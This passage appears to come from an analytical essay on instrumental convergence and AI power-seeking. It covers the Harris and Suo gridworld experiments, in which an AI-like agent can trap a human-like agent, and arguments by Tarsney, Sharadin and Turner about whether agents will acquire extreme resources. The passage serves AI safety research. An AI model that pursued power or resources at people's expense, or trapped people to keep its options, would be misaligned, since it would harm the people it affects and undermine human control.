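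He infers that we can learn more from instrumental convergence about agents that have a good chance of gaining this kind of control. In a world with many powerful agents, like ours today, even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power. Seeking power is also usually risky and can rule out other desirable things, such as a quiet private life. In such a world, we may learn rather little about what agents will do from the fact that power is convergent.

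Whether resources lead to near-absolute power also depends on the environment. If more fuel always gives the captain more control over where she lands, collecting enough may make her nearly certain to land where she wants. But if the current limits her to an 80% chance however much fuel she has, a second tank is useless once the first has brought her to that limit, just as a sixth key is useless when there are only five chests.

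Some agents may also dislike having power. Thorstad notes that most people pursue some money, far fewer pursue great power at other people's expense, and very few seek total control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because most people find world domination unappealing, not only because they expect to fail. Tarsney accepts that agents' preferences about their own actions would probably rule out absolute convergence, since an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to a particular kind of action. He thinks weaker degrees of convergence could survive, because if we know nothing about an agent, we have no reason to think it is more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. That assumption is reasonable under complete ignorance, but it would give bad predictions about people if Thorstad is right about them, and perhaps about machines that people have trained to share their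 scruples.

### Is this true by definition?

Gallow compares the cost-free ability to pursue one's ends to cost-free birthday candles, since both are useful by definition. He adds that power in this sense depends on the agent's ends. If we don't know what Sia wants, we don't know what power would look like for her, and we have no reason to expect it to come at humanity's expense.

Tarsney quotes this objection and admits that his first two propositions might seem too trivial to be interesting. But he defines power by the available lotteries, so we can check whether one situation gives more of it than another without knowing the agent's goals. He also points out that the propositions have consequences for behaviour, since an agent may take a risk to reach a more powerful position. He adds that they cover more specific claims about survival, information and resources.

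How well this ranking works depends on which relation we use. Inclusion doesn't distinguish money from birthday candles. It only requires that a resource leave everything else possible and add something new, and candles do this if they are free and the agent can ignore them, since they add the option of a cake with candles on it. Suppose Sia can already bring about any of a hundred outcomes, the candles add one more, and each is equally likely to be her favourite. The candles are then useful for one goal in 101. If she is indifferent in all the other cases and breaks ties at random, she takes them about 50.5% of the time. This is strict convergence, but it gives us hardly any reason to expect a superintelligence to acquire candles.

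Interiority does better because it distinguishes fuel, which may help a captain reach Ardal, Brekke or Dale, from candles, which don't. It requires an improvement for every goal, and it implies that every agent with a goal would accept at least a small risk to get the resource. It can also be checked against facts: whether fuel gives a captain more power in this sense depends on engines, currents and the depth of the water at Dale, so a single trip to the harbour might refute the claim that it does.

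Applied to resources, Tarsney's reply shows that any expected-utility maximiser with a goal will want a resource if it improves the agent's chances in every direction and getting it doesn't require giving up too much. If we define an all-purpose resource as one that improves chances in this way, its usefulness for all purposes follows from the definition, though Proposition 2 adds that agents will give up something to get it. It is harder to show that money, energy or computing power meets the definition in a given environment. Tarsney doesn't try to prove that, and his propositions couldn't, because they take the sets of available lotteries as given.

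## Mazes with one and two agents: position, time horizon and rivalry

Tarsney's captain has no rivals on the coast. If another ship could take the only berth at Ardal, a full tank would no longer give her an 80% chance of landing there. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo studied this kind of interference in October 2022 by putting two agents in the same small world and calculating how each affects the other's POWER. They first studied one agent alone, in *Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems* (Harris and Suo, 2022).

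### One agent in a maze

Their environments are gridworlds, floors divided into square cells, some walled off. At each step, the agent can stay put or move to an open neighbouring cell. The main maze fits in a 7 × 7 grid and has 31 open cells. Each goal gives every cell an independent random reward between 0 and 1. Harris and Suo computed the best policy for each goal they sampled, using discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99, and averaged the results to get the POWER of each cell.

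When γ is 0.01, the agent cares almost entirely about its next step, so its POWER is highest where it has the most choices for that step. POWER is about 4/5 at a junction with three exits, 3/4 in a corridor and 2/3 at a dead end, where the agent can only stay or step back out. All junctions have about the same POWER, wherever they are in the maze.

When γ is 0.99, the cells with the most POWER are a small group near the middle. Harris and Suo compare two junctions with the same number of exits, one near the edge and one in the center. The bottom right corner is at least ten steps from the junction near the edge, while every cell is within seven steps of the central one. The short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both junctions, but the far-sighted agent has more at the central one.

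To see how much distance matters, suppose only one cell has any reward, and the agent walks there and stays. If the cell is d steps away and gives a reward of 1 per step, the plan is worth γ^(d−1) on the POWER scale:

| Steps to the cell | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.000001 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.000000001 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

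An agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0.1 can reach distant cells as easily as a patient agent can, but it gains little from being closer to them.

The same is true of a resource that takes time to convert. A plantation of young trees might pay for a cello, a new roof or a trip to Lisbon. If the trees take ten years to mature, someone with a yearly γ of 0.9 values the proceeds at 35% of the same sum today, and someone with a γ of 0.5 values them at 0.1%. The loss of value depends on the owner's patience as well as on how long the trees take to mature. An owner who can sell the young plantation for a good price doesn't have to wait.

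Harris and Suo describe POWER as concentrating in fewer cells as γ rises, which they suggest hints at competition between far-sighted agents. But their maps colour each maze from its own lowest value to its highest, so they show how the cells rank and not how much they differ. The POWER of neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01 when γ is 0.99, by Turner and colleagues' result about reversible moves. A patient agent would rather start in the middle, but it loses little by starting elsewhere because it can walk to the middle.

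Harris and Suo also say that POWER always increases with γ. This is true in their mazes, where the agent can stay in any cell, but not for the bottom left room of the building with one-way doors, which leads to a room where the agent can't stay.

### Adding a second agent

The two-agent version has an agent H, which represents a human, and an agent A, which represents a powerful AI. Harris and Suo fix their behaviour in two steps:

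1. H learns the best policy for each of its goals while A moves at random.
2. H's policies stay fixed, and A learns the best response to each of them for each of its own goals.

They then average each agent's results over many pairs of goals. H keeps its old policies even though A no longer moves at random. Harris and Suo chose this setup to model an AI that learns so much faster than people that human behavior seems fixed by comparison.

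At first, the agents can share a cell and pass through each other, and their goals are unrelated. In the 31-cell maze with a γ of 0.1, H's POWER in one position is 0.680 when A is in a corridor and 0.653 when A is at a junction, so H does worse when A has more places to go. A's POWER hardly depends on where H is.

Over all 961 pairs of positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs is −0.54. A correlation of −1 would mean they moved in exactly opposite directions, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. The correlation is also about −0.5 in a 3 × 3 grid without walls. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", because positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other even though their goals are unrelated.

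This is surprising, since neither agent can get in the other's way. It happens because Harris and Suo draw a separate reward for each pair of positions, so H gets one reward for standing in a cell while A is in the corner, and an unrelated reward for standing in the same cell while A is in the middle. Whenever A moves, H faces a new set of rewards.

A one-step example shows how this produces the effect. Suppose H can choose between two cells and cares only about the next step. If A can't move, H picks the better of two random rewards, which averages 0.67. If A might go to either of two cells, and H can't tell which, H chooses between two averages over A's possible moves, the better of which is worth only 0.62. As the number of cells A can move to grows, H's result falls towards 0.5, which is what it would get by moving at random. A doesn't have this problem because it has learned what H will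 do.

If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, H's POWER would depend only on H's position and A's only on A's, so the correlation would be exactly 0. The correlation of −0.54 therefore describes agents that care where the other one is. Some real goals are like this, such as wanting a quiet neighbour. But the result doesn't show that agents with unrelated goals compete for scarce things. Nothing in this version of the maze is scarce, since both agents could stand on the best junction at once.

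### Blocking the way out

*Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Harris and Suo, 2022) then adds a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell. An agent in a corridor now blocks it. The rule changes the correlations as follows:

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| The agents can't share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the rule makes the POWERs less opposed. Each agent has fewer moves when the other is beside it, so both have less POWER in those positions. H's POWER is now lower with A next to it in the corridor (0.640) than with A at the more distant junction (0.651), which reverses the earlier comparison.

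For far-sighted agents, the POWERs become more opposed, mainly because of a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. H has much less POWER in two cells of this corridor when A is close enough to trap it there, and A has its highest POWER in those same positions. When Harris and Suo varied γ, signs of this advantage for A appeared rather suddenly at a value above 0.9.

We can see why being trapped matters more to a patient agent by simplifying the example, so that H's rewards depend only on its own cell. Suppose H is at the inner end of a dead end two cells long:

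| | H can leave | The exit stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| H cares only about the next step | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| H is extremely patient | 0.97 | 0.67 |

The impatient agent could not have moved past the second cell on its next step anyway, so it loses nothing when the exit is blocked. The patient agent loses the chance to settle in the best of all 31 cells. Starting in a dead end does little harm to a patient agent that is alone, but another agent can trap it there permanently.

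Blocking also limits A, which has to stay at the mouth of the corridor to keep H inside. In a comment on the first post, Harris explains that A prefers keeping its own options open to trapping H, but still benefits from being able to trap it. Part of this benefit may again come from how rewards work, since A has goals about where H is. If A cared only about its own cell, it would gain less by holding H in place.

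Harris was replying to a reader's puzzle about bargaining. Suppose Fred would pay anything from $5,000 to $10,000 for a used car, and the seller would accept anything in that range. If Fred makes a binding public promise to pay no more than $5,000, he has fewer options, but the seller's best response is now to accept $5,000. An agent that always chooses well can't benefit from losing options in the one-agent models, but it can when another agent will respond to the loss. Harris answered that whether giving up options helps depends on the situation.

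Harris and Suo present their findings as examples of what can happen, not as a systematic study. The grids are small, and the agents follow computed optimal policies, except that H can't adapt to A. All the rewards come from a uniform distribution, but Harris and Suo point out that real rewards are sparser and often follow power laws, with a few very large values. In early tests, the results also depended on how A behaved while H was learning. Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded, released the code as a toolkit called POWERplay so that other researchers could try different assumptions.

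### Agents that make each other's options more useful

The results are very different if H and A have the same goal. Their POWERs are then equal in every position, and H benefits from A's freedom to move. In the 3 × 3 grid, H's POWER is 0.914 when H is in the centre and A is in a corner, and slightly higher, at 0.921, when they swap places. H gains more from having A in the centre than from being there itself, because A makes better use of the position for their shared goal.

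Harris and Suo also tried giving the agents the same goal with some probability and unrelated goals otherwise. In the small grid, the correlation between the agents' POWERs reaches zero when the probability of a shared goal is about 20%. This threshold depends on how the goals were mixed, so it isn't a general estimate of how much agreement two agents need.

Agents can also increase each other's power by deferring to each other. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any one of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Given how the others would respond, each friend simultaneously has absolute power over the pizza.

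They couldn't all use this power at once to get different pizzas, and the power depends on everyone staying meek. If one of them, Nadia, decides to insist on anchovies, the others can get only an anchovy pizza. Nadia hasn't gained any power in Tarsney's sense, since she could already have had anchovies by asking. So one agent can lose power without another gaining any.

Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. An agent has the power to get a result only if no other agent has the power to prevent it. He leaves open exactly when an agent that seeks power for itself will also have reason to disempower others.

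Whether two agents can use the same resource is a separate question from whether they want to use it in conflicting ways. Two captains can each use a copy of the same chart, but only one ship at a time can tie up at the berth at Ardal. If the second captain never goes to Ardal, the berth is as useful to the first as if she were alone. If he does go, he might take the berth or block it by anchoring across the entrance. He might also agree to trade the berth for some of her fuel, which would make her fuel more useful than if he weren't there.

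Two agents can help each other in general and still compete for a particular resource. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends playing *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and build things. Each may be better off because the other helps with the building, but if one mines a block of gold, the other can't.

Other research tries to design agents that deliberately increase people's power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines human power as people's ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want. The AI agent is meant to support this ability by working out how actions affect what is possible, without first understanding people's values in detail.

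### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent that makes one person's position more useful can make someone else's less useful. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, and whenever either reaches one, a new goal appears somewhere else. Boxes can block their way. In some versions the assistant has a body and pushes or pulls boxes, while in others it can move any box directly.

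Yang and colleagues train the assistant to increase the user's empowerment, which they measure by how much the user's actions affect the resulting state. If someone chooses equally often among four moves, the moves carry two bits of information about the resulting state when each leads to a different one, and none when all lead to the same one. The measure depends on what people actually do as well as what they could do, so someone who always turns left scores zero however many doors are open.

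The assistant has no goal concerning the bystander, but it might still harm the bystander, for instance by moving a box out of the user's path and into the bystander's. To test for this, Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Depending on the conditions, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of randomly generated grids.

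They also prove that this must happen under a certain condition. Suppose the trained assistant takes actions that help the user and harm the bystander five more times than the reference assistant does, after discounting. If the bystander loses at least 0.2 from each such action, the total loss is at least 1. The bystander is worse off overall if everything else the assistant does makes up for less than that loss. This condition is close to requiring that the losses exceed the gains, so the theorem doesn't show how common the problem is.

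Yang and colleagues designed the grids to bring the effect out, so the percentages don't measure how common it is outside the grids either. Their comparison between assistants is more informative. In the same layouts, the rate of harm varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. How much the bystander can do therefore depends on the assistant's objective as well as on the walls and boxes.

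## Whether the weak claim describes agents or the world they act in

In Yang and colleagues' grids, the only thing anyone can do with a box is move it. In a real room, someone could also sit on the box, saw it into shelves or burn it to keep warm. The physical world seems to be full of things with this many uses, and most people have that world in mind when they say resources help with almost any goal.

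### What every action uses

*Instrumental convergence*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, quotes Omohundro's reason for singling out space, time, matter and free energy. All computation and physical action require them, so an agent that wants to change anything will use some of each.

Needing some of a resource doesn't mean that having more would help. A novelist needs air to breathe, but extra air won't improve the novel. Bostrom argues that an agent could use a surplus to run its own mind faster or for longer, make backups, or build defences around whatever it values. He also expects resources to become very easy to acquire. Once an agent can build a space probe that copies itself, it can launch one and let the copies gather material from other stars. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet might keep collecting, because it could use the surplus to guard the planet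 and to calculate better uses for what is there. Each further star might add very little, but collecting it could still be worthwhile because it would take so little effort.

These inputs differ in how fungible and convertible they are:

| Input | Are its units interchangeable? | What limits its uses |
|---|---|---|
| Matter | Yes, for atoms of the same kind | Diamonds need carbon and steel paperclips need iron |
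| Free energy | Mostly, once it is electricity | Conversion and storage lose some of it |
| Space | Yes, apart from where it is | Nobody can move it |
| Time | No, since an hour after the deadline can't replace one before it | Nobody can store it |
| Computation | Mostly, on general-purpose computers | Some steps have to wait for others |

Time hardly fits the definition of a resource, since an agent can't save an hour and use it later. An agent can gain time only indirectly, for example by lasting longer or working faster, and both usually require other resources.

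Computation fits much better. A general-purpose computer can run any program its memory can hold, so an hour of processor time is as useful for forecasting the weather as for playing chess. But more processors don't always help much. If a tenth of a job must be done in sequence, ten processors finish it about five times as fast as one, a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast, and no number of them can make it more than ten times as fast.

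Electricity is probably the closest thing in physics to money. The same supply can run a lathe, a fridge or a radio, and the American grid loses only about 5% of it on the way to customers. In the example with two regions, the agent still gained by taking energy even when half of it was lost in transit.

Other forms of energy are less convertible. An engine that draws heat at one temperature and releases it at a lower one can turn at most this share of the heat into work:

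1 − (lower temperature / higher temperature)

Both temperatures are in kelvins. If a hot spring supplies heat at 60°C and the air is at 20°C, the limit is 1 − 293/333, or 12%. With steam at 600°C, it is 66%. If the air is also at 60°C, the engine can't get any work out of the spring, however much heat the spring contains. Free energy therefore depends on the temperature of the air as well as on the spring.

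### The same kilogram in 1850 and now

In 1850, people used uranium mainly to colour glass and pottery. A kilogram of natural uranium contains about 7 grams of uranium-235, and splitting all the nuclei in those 7 grams releases about as much heat as burning 20 tonnes of coal. Engineers have since learned to build reactors, while the metal and the laws of physics have stayed the same.

Bostrom describes better technology as, at its simplest, a more efficient way of turning given inputs into outputs the agent values. Omohundro expects AI systems to look for such improvements, and gives solar and fusion energy as examples of new ways to use existing resources.

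Computing has a lot of room for this kind of improvement. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would use about 240,000 times the minimum energy.

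Suppose three agents each own a square metre of sunny ground, which receives about 10⁷ joules a day on Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figures. The first has no equipment and gets a warm place to sit. The second has an H100 and a solar panel that captures a fifth of the energy, enough to run the H100 for 48 minutes a day. The third has the same panel and a computer that works at Landauer's limit, so it can do 240,000 times as much computing as the second. They all have the same resource, but it helps them with very different sets of goals.

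So convertibility is a relation between an agent and its environment. In most of the formal models, it looks like a fact about the environment alone, because the agents always find the best policy and can therefore carry out any conversion the rules allow.

We can still treat the weak claim as describing the environment when agents are less capable, by listing only the actions that the agent knows how to perform. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do something similar when they count techniques as resources. But then a physicist and a glassmaker with the same lump of uranium are in different environments.

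### Three readings

The claim that resources are useful for many goals can be read in at least three ways. On the definitional reading, "resource" just means something with many uses. On the conditional reading, resources help with most goals if the environment has certain features. On the empirical reading, our world has those features, so resources do help with most goals here.

The two worlds in which Ines keeps her salt show how the readings differ:

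| Reading, applied to salt | World with the depot | World without it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If salt is a resource, it has many uses, because that is what "resource" means | True | True, because salt isn't a resource there | Nothing |
| If people exchange salt cheaply for what each goal requires, more salt helps with most goals | True | True, because nobody exchanges it | A world with cheap exchange where more salt doesn't help with most goals |
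| More salt helps with most goals here | True | False | Finding that nobody will take the salt |

No discovery could count against the claim on the definitional reading, so Gallow thinks that defining power this way makes the claim uninteresting. One can object only that people don't use the word "power" that way.

Counterexamples to the conditional reading can come from imaginary worlds as well as real ones. Someone might propose that more of a resource helps with most goals whenever its units can be put to many uses, are easy to convert, and can be acquired without ruling anything out. The bag of keys is a counterexample, because the sixth key is useless when there are only five chests. A region that is already in its best state is another. We can repair the conditional by adding that the agent must have enough of whatever else it needs, and that there must still be something to improve.

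If we keep adding conditions, though, we may end up back at the definitional reading, that resources are useful wherever the environment makes them useful. To avoid this, we should be able to check each condition without already knowing which goals the resource helps with. For example, an engineer can measure the losses in a cable, and a burglar can count the chests. We can also check Turner and colleagues' requirement that one set of options contain a copy of another by looking at the graph.

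The empirical reading needs evidence about particular resources, and the evidence sometimes goes against it. In the 1920s, the chemist Fritz Haber tried to extract gold from seawater to help pay Germany's war reparations. The sea contains an enormous amount of gold, and gold could be exchanged for almost anything, but he gave up because he found far too little of it in each tonne of water. The evidence for electricity is stronger, because people already use it for thousands of unrelated purposes. Matter on the other side of the galaxy is harder to judge, because its usefulness depends on probes that nobody has built.

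### The case for a hidden premise

Salt, oil barrels and the energy in region h were each useful in one environment and useless in another, although the agents and their goals stayed the same. So the fact that agents have goals is not enough to show that resources are useful. The argument also needs the premise that the environment allows one thing to serve many of those goals. People tend to leave this premise out because it is true in the examples they think of first.

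Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, states the premise explicitly before criticising the argument. In the intuitive case he presents for energy, someone who has no direct use for more joules can trade them for jewels, and trade the jewels for whatever they need. He adds that this assumes the surplus can be exchanged for other useful goods or for a store of value. If it can't, joules beyond what the agent can use directly are as worthless as salt in the world without a depot.

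In a 2021 post, Turner attributed instrumental convergence mainly to the environment, writing that its structure often causes it. He conceded that randomly generated environments are unlikely to meet the conditions of his theorems, but thought that many of the structured environments researchers use would. In 2024 he added a note saying that he no longer endorsed the post. He still considered its technical explanations correct, but its speculation seemed wrong to him.

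His concession suggests that the weak claim depends partly on the regularity of our world, though it doesn't show that resources are useless in random environments, because his conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A world without that regularity might have a hundred goals, each needing its own metal, which only its own furnace can melt using its own fuel. No step or resource there would help with more than one goal.

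### Is the premise really hidden?

Bostrom's thesis covers "a wide range of situations" as well as a wide range of goals, so a single world where resources are useless doesn't refute it. But it isn't clear which situations count. If they are the ones that arise in our world, the thesis is an empirical claim with a good deal of evidence for it. If they include every environment anyone could describe, we would need some way of weighting them, and Gallow knows of no natural way to do this even for decisions.

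Under Arbital's version, a strategy is instrumentally convergent if, given our beliefs about our universe and about which policies lead to which outcomes, at least 90% of utility functions seem to favour some version of it. The world with a hundred furnaces isn't a counterexample to this, because nobody believes that we live in it.

A second reply is that an unstated premise need not weaken a claim. "Ice floats" assumes that the liquid is water, since ice sinks in pure alcohol. A warning about icebergs is still sound, because ships sail on water. Similarly, if the conditional reading is true and our world has the right features, we can combine the two to reach a substantive conclusion. We can also test each part separately.

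The premise matters more when someone applies the claim to a different environment. An AI system in a closed test may have no use for money, because there is nobody to pay. The forum post *Making alignment a law of the universe* argues that the structure of the environment determines what is widely useful, as it does for knowledge of gravity. It proposes changing the environment that an AI experiences so that being nice to humans is useful and scheming isn't. For a language model, this would mainly mean changing the dominant patterns in its training data.

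Changing the training environment might well affect what the model learns to do, but it wouldn't affect what the model could do with a bank account after training, since shops and power stations would work as before. If the model then worked out what money was good for, its behavior would no longer depend only on the training environment.

A third reply is that the claim still needs agents that choose means to their ends, however much the environment contributes. Arbital says that convergence supervenes on consequentialism, meaning that it comes from agents choosing actions for their consequences and requires nothing else. For example, everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere. They have no separate drive to buy tickets and wouldn't buy just any ticket offered to them. Similarly, a chess program may usually protect its pawns, but it will sacrifice one when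 that leads to checkmate.

Not every agent would use a resource for a goal it could serve. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Giving this agent more keys wouldn't get more chests open, even if there were many chests to open. So the weak claim holds only if the agent would use the resource for the goal in question and the environment is one where using it would work.

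### More than what?

Sharadin's own objection is that claims about what helps with a goal are incomplete until we specify the alternative. He starts by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes the goal more likely, but more likely than what? He considers three answers and gives a counterexample to each:

- **More likely than if the agent did nothing.** Artie has applied for a job that he will get only if he does nothing. Doing nothing is then the best thing he can do, but it doesn't make success more likely than doing nothing.
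- **More likely than if the agent didn't take that action.** Artie will get the job if he writes to either the chair of the department or the dean. If he doesn't write to the chair, he will write to the dean. So writing to the chair guarantees him the job without making it any more likely.
- **More likely than it was before.** Artie now wants tenure. His chance is 95% if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. He will probably publish regularly, which puts his overall chance at about 91% before he decides. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 75%, so it would count as working against tenure.

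Sharadin's solution is to always compare one action with another. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given A than given B. For example, publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

Sharadin then applies this to an agent that might acquire extreme amounts of physical resources. Acquiring them rather than none would promote almost any goal. But an agent that has a reason to prefer extreme resources to none is dangerous only if those are its only choices. Sharadin compares this to Brett, who has a reason to cook and eat people rather than eat poison, whatever his goals are. Brett's neighbours need to worry about this only if his kitchen contains nothing else. Sharadin suggests that we could keep agents out of such situations by giving all of them, including artificial ones, a basic income.

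It would be more worrying if acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources promoted almost every goal. Sharadin thinks this is false. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, a million dollars is no more use to him than one dollar.

The share of goals that more money helps with depends on how much the agent already has. Suppose each goal has a price between $1 and $1 billion, and equally many goals fall into each factor of ten. Raising an agent's wealth to $1 billion helps with practically all of these goals if it starts with $1, two thirds if it starts with $1,000, and one third if it starts with $1 million. If it starts with more than about $32,000, the increase helps with fewer than half. So "more money helps with most goals" can be true of a poor agent and false of a rich one in the same world, even if their goals come from the same distribution.

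Arbital makes a similar point with plane tickets. Paying $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco would get you there, but if somebody else sells one for $400, paying $20,000 isn't a good strategy for most goals. The article still concludes that acquiring resources is convergent, because it is hard to see how never acquiring any more could be better for most goals. It adds that an agent will use every joule it can get if, for any plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule.

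A paperclip maximiser may meet this condition, but someone who wants a stick of gum doesn't. So the disagreement is partly about which goals are typical, and more facts about energy wouldn't settle that. Arbital expects that most simply described utility functions wouldn't favour stopping at a modest level of resources, and that designers would have to work to produce an agent that did. Sharadin asks why we should expect most possible goals to be open-ended, like calculating the digits of π.

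Sharadin adds that even with an open-ended goal, pursuing extreme resources may be a worse bet than pursuing moderate ones, because it is harder and can fail more disastrously. Like Gallow, he would happily have a fortune but would rather not pursue one. This point applies best to agents for whom acquiring resources is difficult, and Bostrom's self-copying probes are meant to make it easy.

The gum example is slightly too strong as an argument about having resources. With a million dollars, Sharadin could pay the shopkeeper to stay open for another minute, so his chance of getting the gum is probably a tiny bit higher than with one dollar, and any increase counts as promotion on his definition. But earning the million first would make him much less likely to have gum right now.

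Sharadin also considers a different account, on which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting 99% of them is a closer match than counting half. Acquiring extra resources doesn't itself add to the count, so on this account the claim about extreme resources fails for most goals. That seems to be a reason not to use this account for means in general, since a bucket might help with the counting even though having one doesn't add to the count either. Sharadin accepts that his opponents could reply by appealing to probability, and that they would then have to face his argument about alternatives.

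### Which plan gets picked

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner criticises people who attribute convergence to reality alone. He criticises Zack Davis for saying that convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and not about AI psychology. He also criticises Rob Bensinger, who imagined picking a random plan, with weights that depend on length, from all the plans that would achieve something as ambitious as running human brains quickly on computers. Bensinger thought that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone.

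Turner includes in "psychology" anything that affects how an AI works out its next action, such as its goals, rules of thumb and search methods. He agrees that reality limits the options. He imagines standing for a few minutes in a long hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to bananas and the other to apples. He can't eat both, whatever he wants and however he thinks. But the hallway doesn't determine which door he goes through.

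For AI systems, he describes reality's contribution as an alignment tax, the chance of success that an agent gives up by considering only safe plans. If a reckless plan would succeed 90% of the time and the best safe plan 70%, the tax is 20 percentage points. An agent that cares only about success picks the reckless plan, and one that rules out unsafe plans picks the safe one, although both choose from the same list. If the safe plan also worked 90% of the time, the tax would be zero, and any harm would come from the way the agent chose. If no safe plan could work, the danger would come from attempting the task at all.

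He also points out that Bensinger is counting plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about how many goals favour an action. Both counts need weights, and weighting plans by length is already an assumption about how an AI comes up with them.

A commenter replied with an analogy in which two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door, and someone wants to close it with more than 55% of the particles on the left. Closing it at a random moment would work about 14% of the time with 100 particles, about 0.07% of the time with 1,000, and about once in 10²³ attempts with 10,000. In principle, a device could track the particles and move the door to let them through in only one direction. But when an ordinary person with an ordinary door fails, a good explanation is that hardly any arrangements of the gas are so lopsided. The commenter didn't claim that AI plans are like this,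 only that Turner hadn't shown that they aren't. Turner answered that it depends on the task and its alignment tax.

This dispute is mainly about which plan an agent will pick, so it bears more directly on the pursuit claim. The weak claim is about how an agent's chances of success differ with and without a resource. An agent averse to lying may pick a different plan, but a generator can still run the same number of machines.

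However, the weak claim also involves counting goals, because it is about many or most of them. The gas analogy suggests that we can ignore the weights when almost any reasonable way of weighting goals gives the same answer. This may well be true of electricity for an agent that starts with none. It isn't true of Dreamland, because Dreamland's appeal depends on whether goals distinguish between one dream and another.

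Turner tried to show in 2021 that the weights can't matter too much. Suppose a goal's weight halves for every extra bit in the program that describes it. If a short program describes a goal that favours the side with fewer options, a slightly longer program can run it and swap the rewards to produce a goal that favours the side with more options. If the extra instructions take c bits, the goals that favour more options have at least 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of those that favour fewer. This guarantee is weak, because only 20 extra bits reduce that fraction to about one in a million. Turner expected the true figure to be much higher, but the symmetry of the environment doesn't prove that it is.

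Turner's emphasis on the environment in 2021 is compatible with his later emphasis on psychology. The theorems always needed some rule leading from goals to actions, such as choosing the optimal policy, and in the later post he insists on stating it. The hallway example shows how the weak claim depends on both the environment and the agent. Suppose there is a doorstop on the floor that would hold either door open, and enough time to visit both rooms. Whether it would let Turner eat both a banana and an apple depends on the doors and on whether he knows how to use a doorstop. Whether it is useful for most goals also depends on how many people want both kinds of fruit, because someone who wants only a banana doesn't need it.
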